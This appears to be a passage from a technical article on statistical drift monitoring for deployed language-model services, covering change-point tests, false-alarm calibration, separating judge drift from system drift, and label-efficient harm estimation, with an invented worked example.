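That detector used the same settings for four classifiers and raised false alarms on 0–1% of unchanged streams. Those streams came from the same 500 scores, so the experiment did not measure how the detector handles new benign traffic. The detector was also slow to detect weak shifts. When the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 20%, it detected 13% of the changes in Llama Guard's scores, while a test on the whole distribution of scores detected 97%.

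### Tokens from one conversation

Neighbouring tokens provide overlapping evidence. Itkin measured an autocorrelation time of about 22 tokens for the learned score in the hallucination-onset study, so in a long average, roughly 22 tokens carry as much information as one independent observation. A window of 30 tokens therefore carries as much as about 1.4 independent observations.

A longer window cannot remove all the dependence between raw activations. Cagnetta and Acevedo ran 500 texts through five language models and computed the average similarity between the last token's activation and the activation $\tau$ tokens earlier, after subtracting the mean at each position. The similarity vanished within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but in the deepest it levelled off and stayed positive across the whole text. This plateau disappeared when they also subtracted each text's own average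 activation, so it came from an offset shared by all the tokens in a text.

If such an offset accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the variance and the rest is independent, then $n$ tokens are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With $\rho = 0.2$, 300 tokens are worth 4.9, and no number of tokens is worth more than 5. This is a strong argument for recording one summary per conversation and treating conversations as the units.

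Activations also vary with position in the text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, a measure of how many directions the data locally occupy, rose steadily with token position. The correlation between tokens also depended on position, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. The spread of activations can therefore change when users write longer prompts, even if the model has not changed. The monitor should record length along with each summary, or compare activations only at matched positions.

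As with batches, a useful summary of a conversation includes the scatter of its tokens as well as their average, but it should also include the conversation's length. The delay is usually small for a busy service. At 100,000 responses a day and five responses per conversation, 100 summaries take about seven minutes to arrive, provided many conversations run at once. Conversations can still depend on one another, and the remedy is again to resample whole blocks of time.

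### What rescaling to unit length does

For embeddings of length 1, the total variance and the squared length of the mean add up to 1, so neither can change alone. If the total variance rises from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, the length of the mean must fall from 0.447 to 0.387.

Suppose half of all responses have unit embedding $u_1$ and half have $u_2$, at right angles to each other. The total variance is 0.5. If a billing error raises the share of responses at $u_1$ to 90%, the mean moves by 0.57 and the total variance falls to 0.18. Separate tests for mean and variance would both raise an alarm, but the alarms share one cause and are not independent evidence. If instead a third topic's embedding, at right angles to both, replaces $u_2$, the mean moves by 0.71 and the total variance stays at 0.5.

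The same constraint applies to activations recorded just after a step that rescales every vector to a fixed length, as many models do before each layer. Recording them before that step preserves changes in length, but also the massive activations. For embeddings available only at unit length, the separate question about spread is how much variance lies along each group of directions and which coordinates vary together.

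### When the traffic changes

Leong's main experiment tested a monitor on streams with a known change point. The monitor recorded a safety classifier's danger scores and computed the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of recent and reference scores. Each stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The experiment covered all 800 combinations of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds.

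Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm. Leong counted a detection as valid only if the alarm came after the shift and an unchanged control stream set off none, and 86.8% of the shifted streams met both conditions. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100. The fastest classifier depended on the type of prompt. The test took 28 prompts to detect paraphrased harmful prompts in the scores of DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier, and 70 in Llama Guard's. For prompts with optimised suffixes, it took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard.

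These figures provide little evidence about subtle drift, because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were benign. The monitor mainly detected a jump in the share of harmful prompts from nearly none to nearly all. In one of the five conditions, the software truncated long texts, so the classifiers received only harmless introductory material for two-thirds of them.

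The false-alarm results are more transferable. Leong set each threshold at the 97th percentile of the maxima from 50 unchanged streams, which should give a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the measured rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Fifty streams are too few to locate that percentile accurately. Recalibrating on mixed benign traffic reversed the 5.4-fold rise in false alarms described earlier, lowering the rate from 23.4% to 2.6%. On the same traffic, the false-alarm rate of a CUSUM went to 100% in one run and hardly changed in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

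Leong also compared the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor with a betting test and a kernel test on smaller sets of 120 shifted streams. The betting test detected every shift and raised no false alarms on 40 unchanged streams, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 8.8%. With the same 500 reference scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor took an average of 27.5 prompts to detect a shift, compared with 35.7 for the betting test. The kernel test used the classifiers' embeddings and detected every shift in the first window it examined. That window contained only shifted prompts, so the kernel test's delay of 100 prompts is not comparable with the other delays. Its false-alarm rates, measured on 30 windows per classifier, ranged from 0% to 10%.

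Reweighting the reference sample seems a natural way to allow for changed traffic. If billing questions have become twice as common, each billing question in the reference sample counts twice in the comparison of responses. The weight for a prompt is its density in the new data divided by its density in the old, and a common way to estimate this ratio is to train a classifier to tell new data from old.

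Leong used logistic regression to reweight the reference prompts and adjust the classifiers' uncertainty estimates after an alarm, but the method failed for three of the four classifiers. In hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the regression separated the new data from the old perfectly, so every reference prompt received the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Even when Leong split unchanged data at random, the regression for one classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training data but was near chance on held-out data.

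Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components restored varied weights for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but with 128 components the weights stopped varying again for both. Even with 32 components, Llama Guard's 300 weighted reference prompts provided only as much information as about 20 equally weighted ones, so a test of spread would have little power. Operators who can choose the prompts can avoid this problem by sending a fixed set.

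### When there is no clean reference period

Calibration assumes that the system was working normally at some point. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a setting where this assumption failed. In 100-turn conversations, a model had to keep track of something such as a budget or a warehouse, and every turn had one exact answer. Some conversations kept the difficulty of the questions constant, and these stationary conversations were supposed to supply the false-alarm thresholds.

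Accuracy started at about 0.6 for all three models and was only about 0.1 from turn 21 onwards, even in the stationary conversations. The decline began at the first turn, before a detector could form a baseline. With a correct summary of the current state instead of the full history, accuracy on the easy stationary questions stayed between 0.82 and 0.86. For accuracy monitoring, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target. Monitors of other quality measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

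The spread of the answers narrowed during this failure. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. An alarm for increased spread would not have gone off, and an alarm for decreased spread could not have distinguished a confident, correct model from one that had settled on a wrong state. The models in the study are small or old by late-2026 standards. Şenol tried a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest questions were too easy for that model to suit the design.

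Thresholds also failed to transfer between models. Şenol tuned a CUSUM on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, with the correct state summaries supplied. It detected 13 of 18 scheduled changes and raised no alarms on 12 stationary conversations. With the same settings on Llama-3 70B, it detected 14 changes but raised three false alarms.

Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little data. Suppose a monitor averages $W$ right-or-wrong answers from each of $m$ conversations. If the answers are independent, detecting a fall in accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$ with probability $\beta$, at a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$, requires

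$$p_0 - p_1 \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}},$$

where $z_q$ is the $q$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. For a single look at 20 turns, starting from 80% accuracy, with $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 80%, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points in one conversation and 5 points in 18 pooled conversations. Şenol's simulations of complete monitors gave larger values, about 50 points and 10.

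Pooling data across conversations also lets an operator account for the moving baseline by comparing turn 15 of today's conversations with turn 15 of the reference conversations. The usual decline then becomes part of the baseline. The test will detect a change in that decline but not whether the decline itself is bad, because it compares the system with its past rather than with a standard of correctness.

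A threshold set on one model's activations cannot be moved to another model without some translation, because the models' coordinates differ. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace the coordinates with the angles between each activation vector and the vectors for a shared set of 300 to 600 example prompts. They trained classifiers on these angles in one model and applied them unchanged to others. AUC fell only from 96.2% to 95.9% on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but from 89.1% to 72.5% on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions.

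That is evidence that a classifier can transfer, but it doesn't show that a false-alarm threshold can. Angles also don't depend on vector length, so scaling up all activations by the same factor would leave every angle unchanged. It is still safest to collect a new reference sample after a model update.

### Which guarantees survive

The table assumes one summary per conversation, conversations that are close to independent, and a reference sample with the same mix of traffic.

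| Guarantee | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| ARL of at least $e^h$ for a CUSUM | No, because it needs the exact density of normal data |
| Exact thresholds for graph-spanning ratios | No, because they need normal data with equal variances |
| Exact error rate of one permutation test | Yes, for any tails and any covariance |
| ARL of at least $1/\alpha$ for an e-detector | Yes, if the expected return on normal data is known to be zero or less; only in the limit if a reference sample supplies it |
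| Chu–Stinchcombe–White limit on any false alarm | Approximately, for a few scores and a long, stable reference sample |
| Thresholds from resampled conversations | As an empirical rate, to be checked on data kept aside |

The permutation test's guarantee survives clipping, whitening and projection onto principal components if the operator fits these steps on separate data, but it covers only a single test. The e-detector's guarantee covers continuous monitoring, and heavy tails don't invalidate it because the e-detector's bets are bounded.

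Estimating the baseline weakens the guarantees of betting tests in practice as well as in theory. In Leong's simulations of a related betting test with a 5% false-alarm limit, the false-alarm rate over 500 steps was at most 0.8% with the true mean score and up to 4.5% with a mean estimated from 500 scores. Both rates are within the limit, but estimating the mean removed much of the margin. None of these guarantees covers a change in the mix of users, which is a real change in the distribution even if the model stays the same.

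### Mean and spread tested separately

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run separate sequential tests for the mean and the spread of a language model's activations at a stated false-alarm rate. Itkin compared the mean and covariance parts of a CUSUM, but used text statistics, source-support scores and log-probabilities. Leong's kernel test used embeddings from inside the classifiers, but it combined every kind of change in one statistic.

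One measurement suggests that anomalous inputs can have only a small effect on the spread of activations. *In Machina N400* (2025) compared the hidden states of Phi-2, a small language model, on normal sentences and on sentences with a semantic anomaly. The effective dimension, a measure of spread, was higher for the anomalous sentences in the early layers, by at most 1.9 dimensions, and slightly lower in the deeper layers. A monitor that pooled all layers could average out these differences.

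*EigenTrack* (2025) comes closest to a spread monitor. It tracks the variances of activations along their principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, in a sliding window and compares them with the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution of eigenvalues expected from pure noise. In its experiments, the eigenvalues moved towards that law on hallucinated and unfamiliar text, while a few directions stayed clearly dominant on factual text.

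The justification for using that law as a baseline is weaker than the experimental result. *EigenTrack* argues that normalisation inside the model makes activations roughly centred and only weakly correlated across dimensions. But normalisation rescales the coordinates of one token at a time. It does not equalise the variances of different directions across tokens or make neighbouring tokens independent, as the law requires. Distance from the noise law may still be a useful score for a monitor, but its alarm threshold has to be set using conversations with no shift.

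## Reading an alarm: what changed and whether it matters

An alarm can be weak evidence of a change even when the monitor is well calibrated. If a monitor raises one false alarm a month and the system changes about once every three months, about three out of four alarms are false. The operator should therefore keep recording after an alarm and check whether the change persists.

The data that set off the alarm are a biased sample, because the monitor stopped when they looked unusual. A monitor that stops only when its estimate of a shift exceeds 0.5 standard deviations will report a shift larger than that even if the true shift is 0.3 standard deviations. Observations recorded after the alarm don't have this bias, so an ordinary test on them keeps its stated error rate if the operator fixes the sample size in advance.

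### Locating the change point

A CUSUM estimates the change point as the last time its total was zero. For a stored stretch of vectors, the operator can choose the split with the largest weighted gap between the averages on each side, as the embedding version of Zhou and colleagues' monitor does. *Practically significant change points in high dimension* uses weights that favour splits near the middle more strongly, which helps because a split near either end bases one of the averages on very few observations.

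A likelihood ratio test for mean and variance together can locate a change in either, but it needs a minimum segment length. A segment of only two observations sometimes has nearly equal values, which makes its estimated variance close to zero and the likelihood ratio very large. False positives therefore tend to fall two observations from either end of the data, according to *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022). For 1,000 observations and a 5% error rate, requiring at least 10 observations on each side of the change lowers the threshold from 17.3 to 13.5.

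For independent normal data and a small shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in a known direction, the usual 95% interval for the change point is about $\pm 11/\delta^2$ observations. That is 44 observations on either side for a shift of 0.5, and 1,100 for a shift of 0.1. A longer recording doesn't narrow the interval, because only observations near the change point help locate it. At 100,000 responses a day, 1,100 responses arrive in 16 minutes, so the interval is often narrow enough to match the change to an entry in the release log.

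This interval doesn't account for how the data determined when the monitor stopped. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) gives the first general method that does. The method constructs a confidence set from the data up to the alarm, works with any detector, and assumes nothing about the distribution after the change.

*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) shows how such a correction can work. For each candidate time $t$, the method accumulates evidence against a change at $t$ and keeps $t$ in the set unless that evidence exceeds $1/(\alpha r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the probability that an unchanged stream would reach time $t$ without an alarm. Evidence against the true change point $T$ exceeds this limit with probability at most $\alpha r_T$. Dividing by $r_T$ shows that, among streams that reach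 $T$ without an alarm, the method wrongly excludes $T$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If false alarms have exponential waiting times and $t$ equals the average run length (ARL), $r_t$ is 0.37, so the correction requires one extra nat of evidence to exclude $t$. The guarantee covers only alarms that come after a real change.

### Separating a shift from a widening

Suppose a window is half old data and half new, and the mean shifted by $\delta$ between them. The window's average lies halfway between the two means, so each half is centred $\delta/2$ away from it, which adds $\delta^2/4$ to the variance. A shift of two standard deviations therefore doubles the variance along its direction, although neither half is more spread out than before. If a fraction $\pi$ of the window is new, the shift adds $\pi(1-\pi)\delta^2$. The same formula applies when a small subgroup moves, so telling the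 two cases apart requires the order of the observations, which a histogram of the window discards.

In an example from *Bivariate change point detection* (2019), two large changes in the mean led to two false detections of a change in variance, while small changes in the mean led to none. The remedy is to compute each variance around the mean of its own segment. *Multi-scale detection of variance changes in renewal processes* (2016), a study of the timing of nerve impulses, recommends first locating changes in the impulse rate, with a method that tolerates changing variance, and then testing the variance. In its simulations, variance changes were detected almost as well when the rate changes had to be estimated as when they were known.

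For a monitoring stream, this means splitting the window at the estimated change point and computing the variance on each side. Misplacing the split by $m$ observations adds about $m\delta^2/n$ to the variance of a side of length $n$. At the edge of the 95% interval, $m = 11/\delta^2$, so the excess is about $11/n$ whatever the size of the shift, or 11% with 100 observations on a side and 1% with 1,000. Leaving out the observations inside the interval removes most of this excess.

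A gradual drift is harder to remove. A steady drift in the mean totaling $\delta$ across the window adds $\delta^2/12$ to the variance, and splitting the window in half still leaves $\delta^2/48$ on each side. A plot of the running average will usually show a drift large enough to matter.

A change in variance alters the noise in a mean statistic but not its average. *Bivariate change point detection* finds that variance changes have practically no effect on the detection of mean changes, but this holds only for the average. If the variance quadruples while the mean stays the same, with 1,000 observations before the change and 50 after, a test of the means that pools the two variances at a nominal 5% level would report a shift about 29% of the time. The test should use a separate variance for each side of the change.

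*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests two simple tests for a single coordinate. The Mann–Whitney test compares the values before and after the change by rank. With 20 observations on each side, there are 400 pairs of old and new values. The new value is expected to be larger in 200 of them if nothing changed, and the test rejects at the 5% level if the count is at most 127 or at least 273. Levene's test replaces each value with its distance from the mean or median of its own side and compares the average distances, so a shift in the mean doesn't affect the result.

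Running these tests on all 384 coordinates at the 5% level would flag about 19 by chance, so the operator needs a stricter cut-off. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) studies procedures for finding the coordinates responsible, and reports that they behave similarly for changes in mean, variance and covariance. For a single coordinate, the largest of the adaptive CUSUM's eight totals already indicates the kind of change.

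### A general widening or a few altered responses

If the variance is still higher after the split, the next step is to look at the squared distances from the new mean. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, raising every variance by 10% raises both the median squared distance and the 99th percentile by about 10%. If instead 5% of responses move six standard deviations in one direction, the median rises by only about 1%, but the 99th percentile rises by about 12%.

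The most distant responses are also the ones to read first. In the second case, altered responses make up about 60% of the most distant 5%, compared with 5% of all responses. Someone who reads 20 of the most distant responses alongside 20 chosen at random, without knowing which are which, has a good chance of spotting what the altered ones have in common. After a general widening, the distant responses are more extreme examples of the usual kinds. A language model can propose yes/no questions to help describe the difference.

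The leading direction of the new covariance separates the groups more sharply. If the coordinates were uncorrelated with variance 1 before the change, 1,000 responses after it are enough to estimate this direction so closely that altered responses lie about 5.7 standard deviations out along the estimate. The operator should estimate the direction from one half of the data and look for the outlying group in the other half, because the estimated direction exaggerates the spread of the data used to find it.

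When an alarm reflects a drop in variance, pairs of responses that lie unusually close together will show whether the model has begun to repeat itself. Responses far from the others are of little use here.

### Did the system change, or the judge?

Comparing live traffic with fixed prompts helps separate a change in users from a change in the model. If the stream consists of scores from another language model, the judge, then the judge may have changed instead. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a way to tell a change in the judge from a change in the monitored product. Before monitoring starts, people score a set of *anchor* items, which then stay fixed. At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. A change in the product cannot alter the anchors, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

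A betting test, similar to an e-detector but starting with a single unit, monitors this gap in both directions for each scoring criterion. It limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, here to 10%. A second betting test monitors the product's scores for a fall. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product test (the *guard window*), the verdict is "judge". If only the product test raises an alarm, it is "system".

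Li ran the method on two datasets, HelpSteer2 (responses from assistants) and TL;DR (summaries), with 60 random seeds for each condition. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. A common alternative, which repeats a z-test on a rolling window at every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. The anchor test raised false alarms on 3% of each.

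Detecting a real change of judge from one Gemini version to another depended on the anchor budget. The new version raised average scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Anchor items | Re-scoring | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Once every 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Once every 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Once every 5 items | 100% | 83% |

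Even with the largest budget, the median delay was about 500 items. A CUSUM-type test calibrated on the same anchor scores detected only 8% of these changes on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

The product test detects only falls in scores, so the new version could not cause a false "system" verdict by raising them. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case because it lowered the scores of an unchanged product. With 200 anchors and a guard window of 50 items, the method returned a false "system" verdict in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and 5 of 120 TL;DR runs. Widening the window to 300 items reduced these errors to 10 and 0.

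Using too few anchors can be worse than using none, because they can make a wrong verdict seem confirmed. With 50 anchors, a guard window of 50 and an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, the product test usually raised its alarm long before the anchor test did. The verdict was wrongly "system" in 98 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs and 112 of the 120 TL;DR runs in which the judge had changed.

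A verdict of "judge" doesn't rule out a change in the product. When both change, the method reports "judge" by design, because the product scores are unreliable until someone recalibrates the judge. A more lenient judge can also hide a real decline in the product.

The anchor test tracks only the average gap. The two Gemini versions gave identical scores to only 63–84% of items, depending on the criterion, although the averages moved little. The test would miss a judge whose scores became more erratic around the same average. An additional betting test on the squared gap could detect that change, but it would use part of the false-alarm budget.

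### Measuring harm with a few labels

The distribution can change without making the system worse. Suppose a model answers 4% of billing questions and 10% of technical questions wrongly. If billing questions rise from half the traffic to 90%, the responses change a lot, but the overall error rate falls from 7% to 4.6%.

Establishing harm requires correct answers for at least some of the traffic, and these are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a few true labels with many labels from another model. Let $\ell$ be the loss measured against a true label, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let $\tilde\ell$ be the loss measured against the other model's label. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled examples in a time step, the estimated risk is

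$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\tilde\ell_j \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\left(\ell_i-\eta\,\tilde\ell_i\right).$$

The two terms containing $\tilde\ell$ cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the other model's labels are. Good labels reduce its variance. The weight $\eta$, which the method sets from past data, controls how much the estimate relies on the labels.

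The monitor averages these estimates over all steps so far. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that running risk exceeds an upper bound on the reference risk plus a tolerance the operator chooses. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit. Zhang and colleagues call this guarantee assumption-free, but it requires a bounded loss, at least one true label per step, and labelled and unlabelled examples drawn at random from the same traffic. Labelling only the conversations that users complain about would violate the last condition.

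In one experiment, a small Qwen model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. The running risk passed the tolerance at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 supplying the extra labels, the average alarm step fell to 450. An image experiment gave a similar gain, with alarms at about step 760 instead of 800.

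These delays would be much longer for a shift that came late, because the running risk averages over every earlier step. If the same jump in risk had come at step 2,000 instead of 200, the running risk would have taken about 800 steps instead of 80 to pass the tolerance. The operator can avoid this by restarting the average after an alarm from another test.

### Measuring harm without labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method for classifiers. Many slightly different models fit the training data about equally well, and D3M checks whether they agree on the new inputs. If they do, the training data probably determine the answers; otherwise, the deployed model's predictions may be guesses.

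D3M has three steps:

1. Train the classifier with a probability distribution over its final layer, so that sampling from it gives many plausible sets of predictions.
2. Draw many batches of normal inputs. For each batch, record the largest share of inputs on which any sampled set disagrees with the classifier's own predictions.
3. Compute the same number for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

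The method needs neither labels nor the training data once the model is deployed. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that the method detected at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% per batch.

| Inputs per batch | Heart disease records | CIFAR-10.1 images | Tissue slides from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

D3M's main attraction is that it can ignore harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues used records from seven hospitals to train a model to predict death within 14 days. Over the following years the patients changed but the model's accuracy hardly did, and D3M raised few alarms compared with tests for any change in distribution. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to patients over 85, its performance fell and D3M detected the drop.

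The detection rates are probably higher than an operator would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly for how well they detected the harmful shifts, which an operator would not yet have seen. They also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on normal data. Results for small batches varied widely between runs.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same. If a company changes its refund policy, the old answers become wrong, but the inputs and the models' disagreement do not change. The method also fails if plausible models can already disagree as much on normal inputs as on the new ones, which is more likely when the classifier is poorly trained. D3M is therefore better suited to deciding what to label than to replacing labels. It also needs a fixed set of classes, so it could monitor a safety classifier but not open-ended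 text.

### Changes too small to matter

With enough data, every difference becomes statistically significant. Given a million independent responses on each side, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations lies seven standard errors from zero. *Practically significant change points in high dimension* therefore replaces the hypothesis of no change with the hypothesis that the change is no larger than a stated size $\Delta$:

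$$H_0:\; \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{p}\le\Delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the mean vectors and $p$ the number of coordinates. The test estimates the left-hand side by $T$, leaving out pairs of observations close together in time, and rejects when $T > \Delta + qV$. Here $V$ is a self-normalising term, and $q$ comes from a table. An operator who can't settle on $\Delta$ in advance can report a confidence interval for the size of the change instead.

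Dividing by $p$ dilutes a sparse change. If 4 of 384 coordinates each move by one standard deviation, the result is 0.01, the same as if all 384 moved by a tenth. The alternative measure is the signal per active component,

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{\|\delta\|_0}},$$

where $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of coordinates that changed. It is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

This measure requires the test to identify the changed coordinates first. In simulations with 200 observations of 400 coordinates, the test found nearly all the changed coordinates when the data were independent, and at least 97% of those it selected had changed. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, it found only 47–76% of the changed coordinates. The shifts were large, at least 1.4 standard deviations per changed coordinate in the independent case.

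The proof for the sparse measure requires each coordinate either to stay exactly the same or to change by more than a minimum amount. This is in tension with the case for a tolerance, which is that no coordinate ever stays exactly the same. Both versions of the test examine changes in the mean of a finished dataset, so they can assess an alarm but not raise one.

### One alarm from start to finish

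The numbers in this example are invented. A company's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, and a monitor records 20 coordinates for each, scaled to be uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. One afternoon the tests for mean and spread both raise alarms. The operator keeps recording, and the change persists. The estimated change point is uncertain by about ten conversations, or less than a minute, and coincides with a software release. The operator then takes a window of 600 conversations from before the release and 400 from after it, in which two directions stand out.

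| | Whole window | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, direction A | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance, direction A | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean, direction B | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Variance, direction B | 1.71 | 1.00 | 2.71 |

Along direction A, responses have become more formal. The extra variance there disappears after the split, so it came entirely from the shift in the mean. Along direction B, the variance itself has risen. Of the 20 most distant conversations, 17 concern refunds and quote an outdated policy, compared with none of 20 randomly chosen conversations. Refund conversations that quote this policy make up about 5% of the traffic and lie about six standard deviations out along direction B.

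The responses to fixed prompts have also become more formal, so the model has changed, not only its users. The fixed prompts contain no refund questions, so the operator sends the 17 refund questions to the previous release, which quotes the current policy in 16 cases. The company's automatic judge scores its anchor items as before.

Reviewers then label 200 random conversations from before the release and 200 from after it, leaving out the refund group. They find 9 wrong answers before and 8 after. The 95% interval for the change in the error rate runs from −4.5 to +3.5 percentage points, within the company's tolerance of 5 points. In the refund group, 15 of the 17 answers are wrong. If those 17 are typical, the release causes almost 900 wrong refund answers a day. The operator restores the previous refund documents, keeps the more formal style and collects a new reference sample.

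Without the diagnosis, the reviewers would probably have labelled 200 conversations from all traffic after the release and found about 16 wrong answers, compared with 9 before it. Chance alone produces a difference that large about one time in seven.
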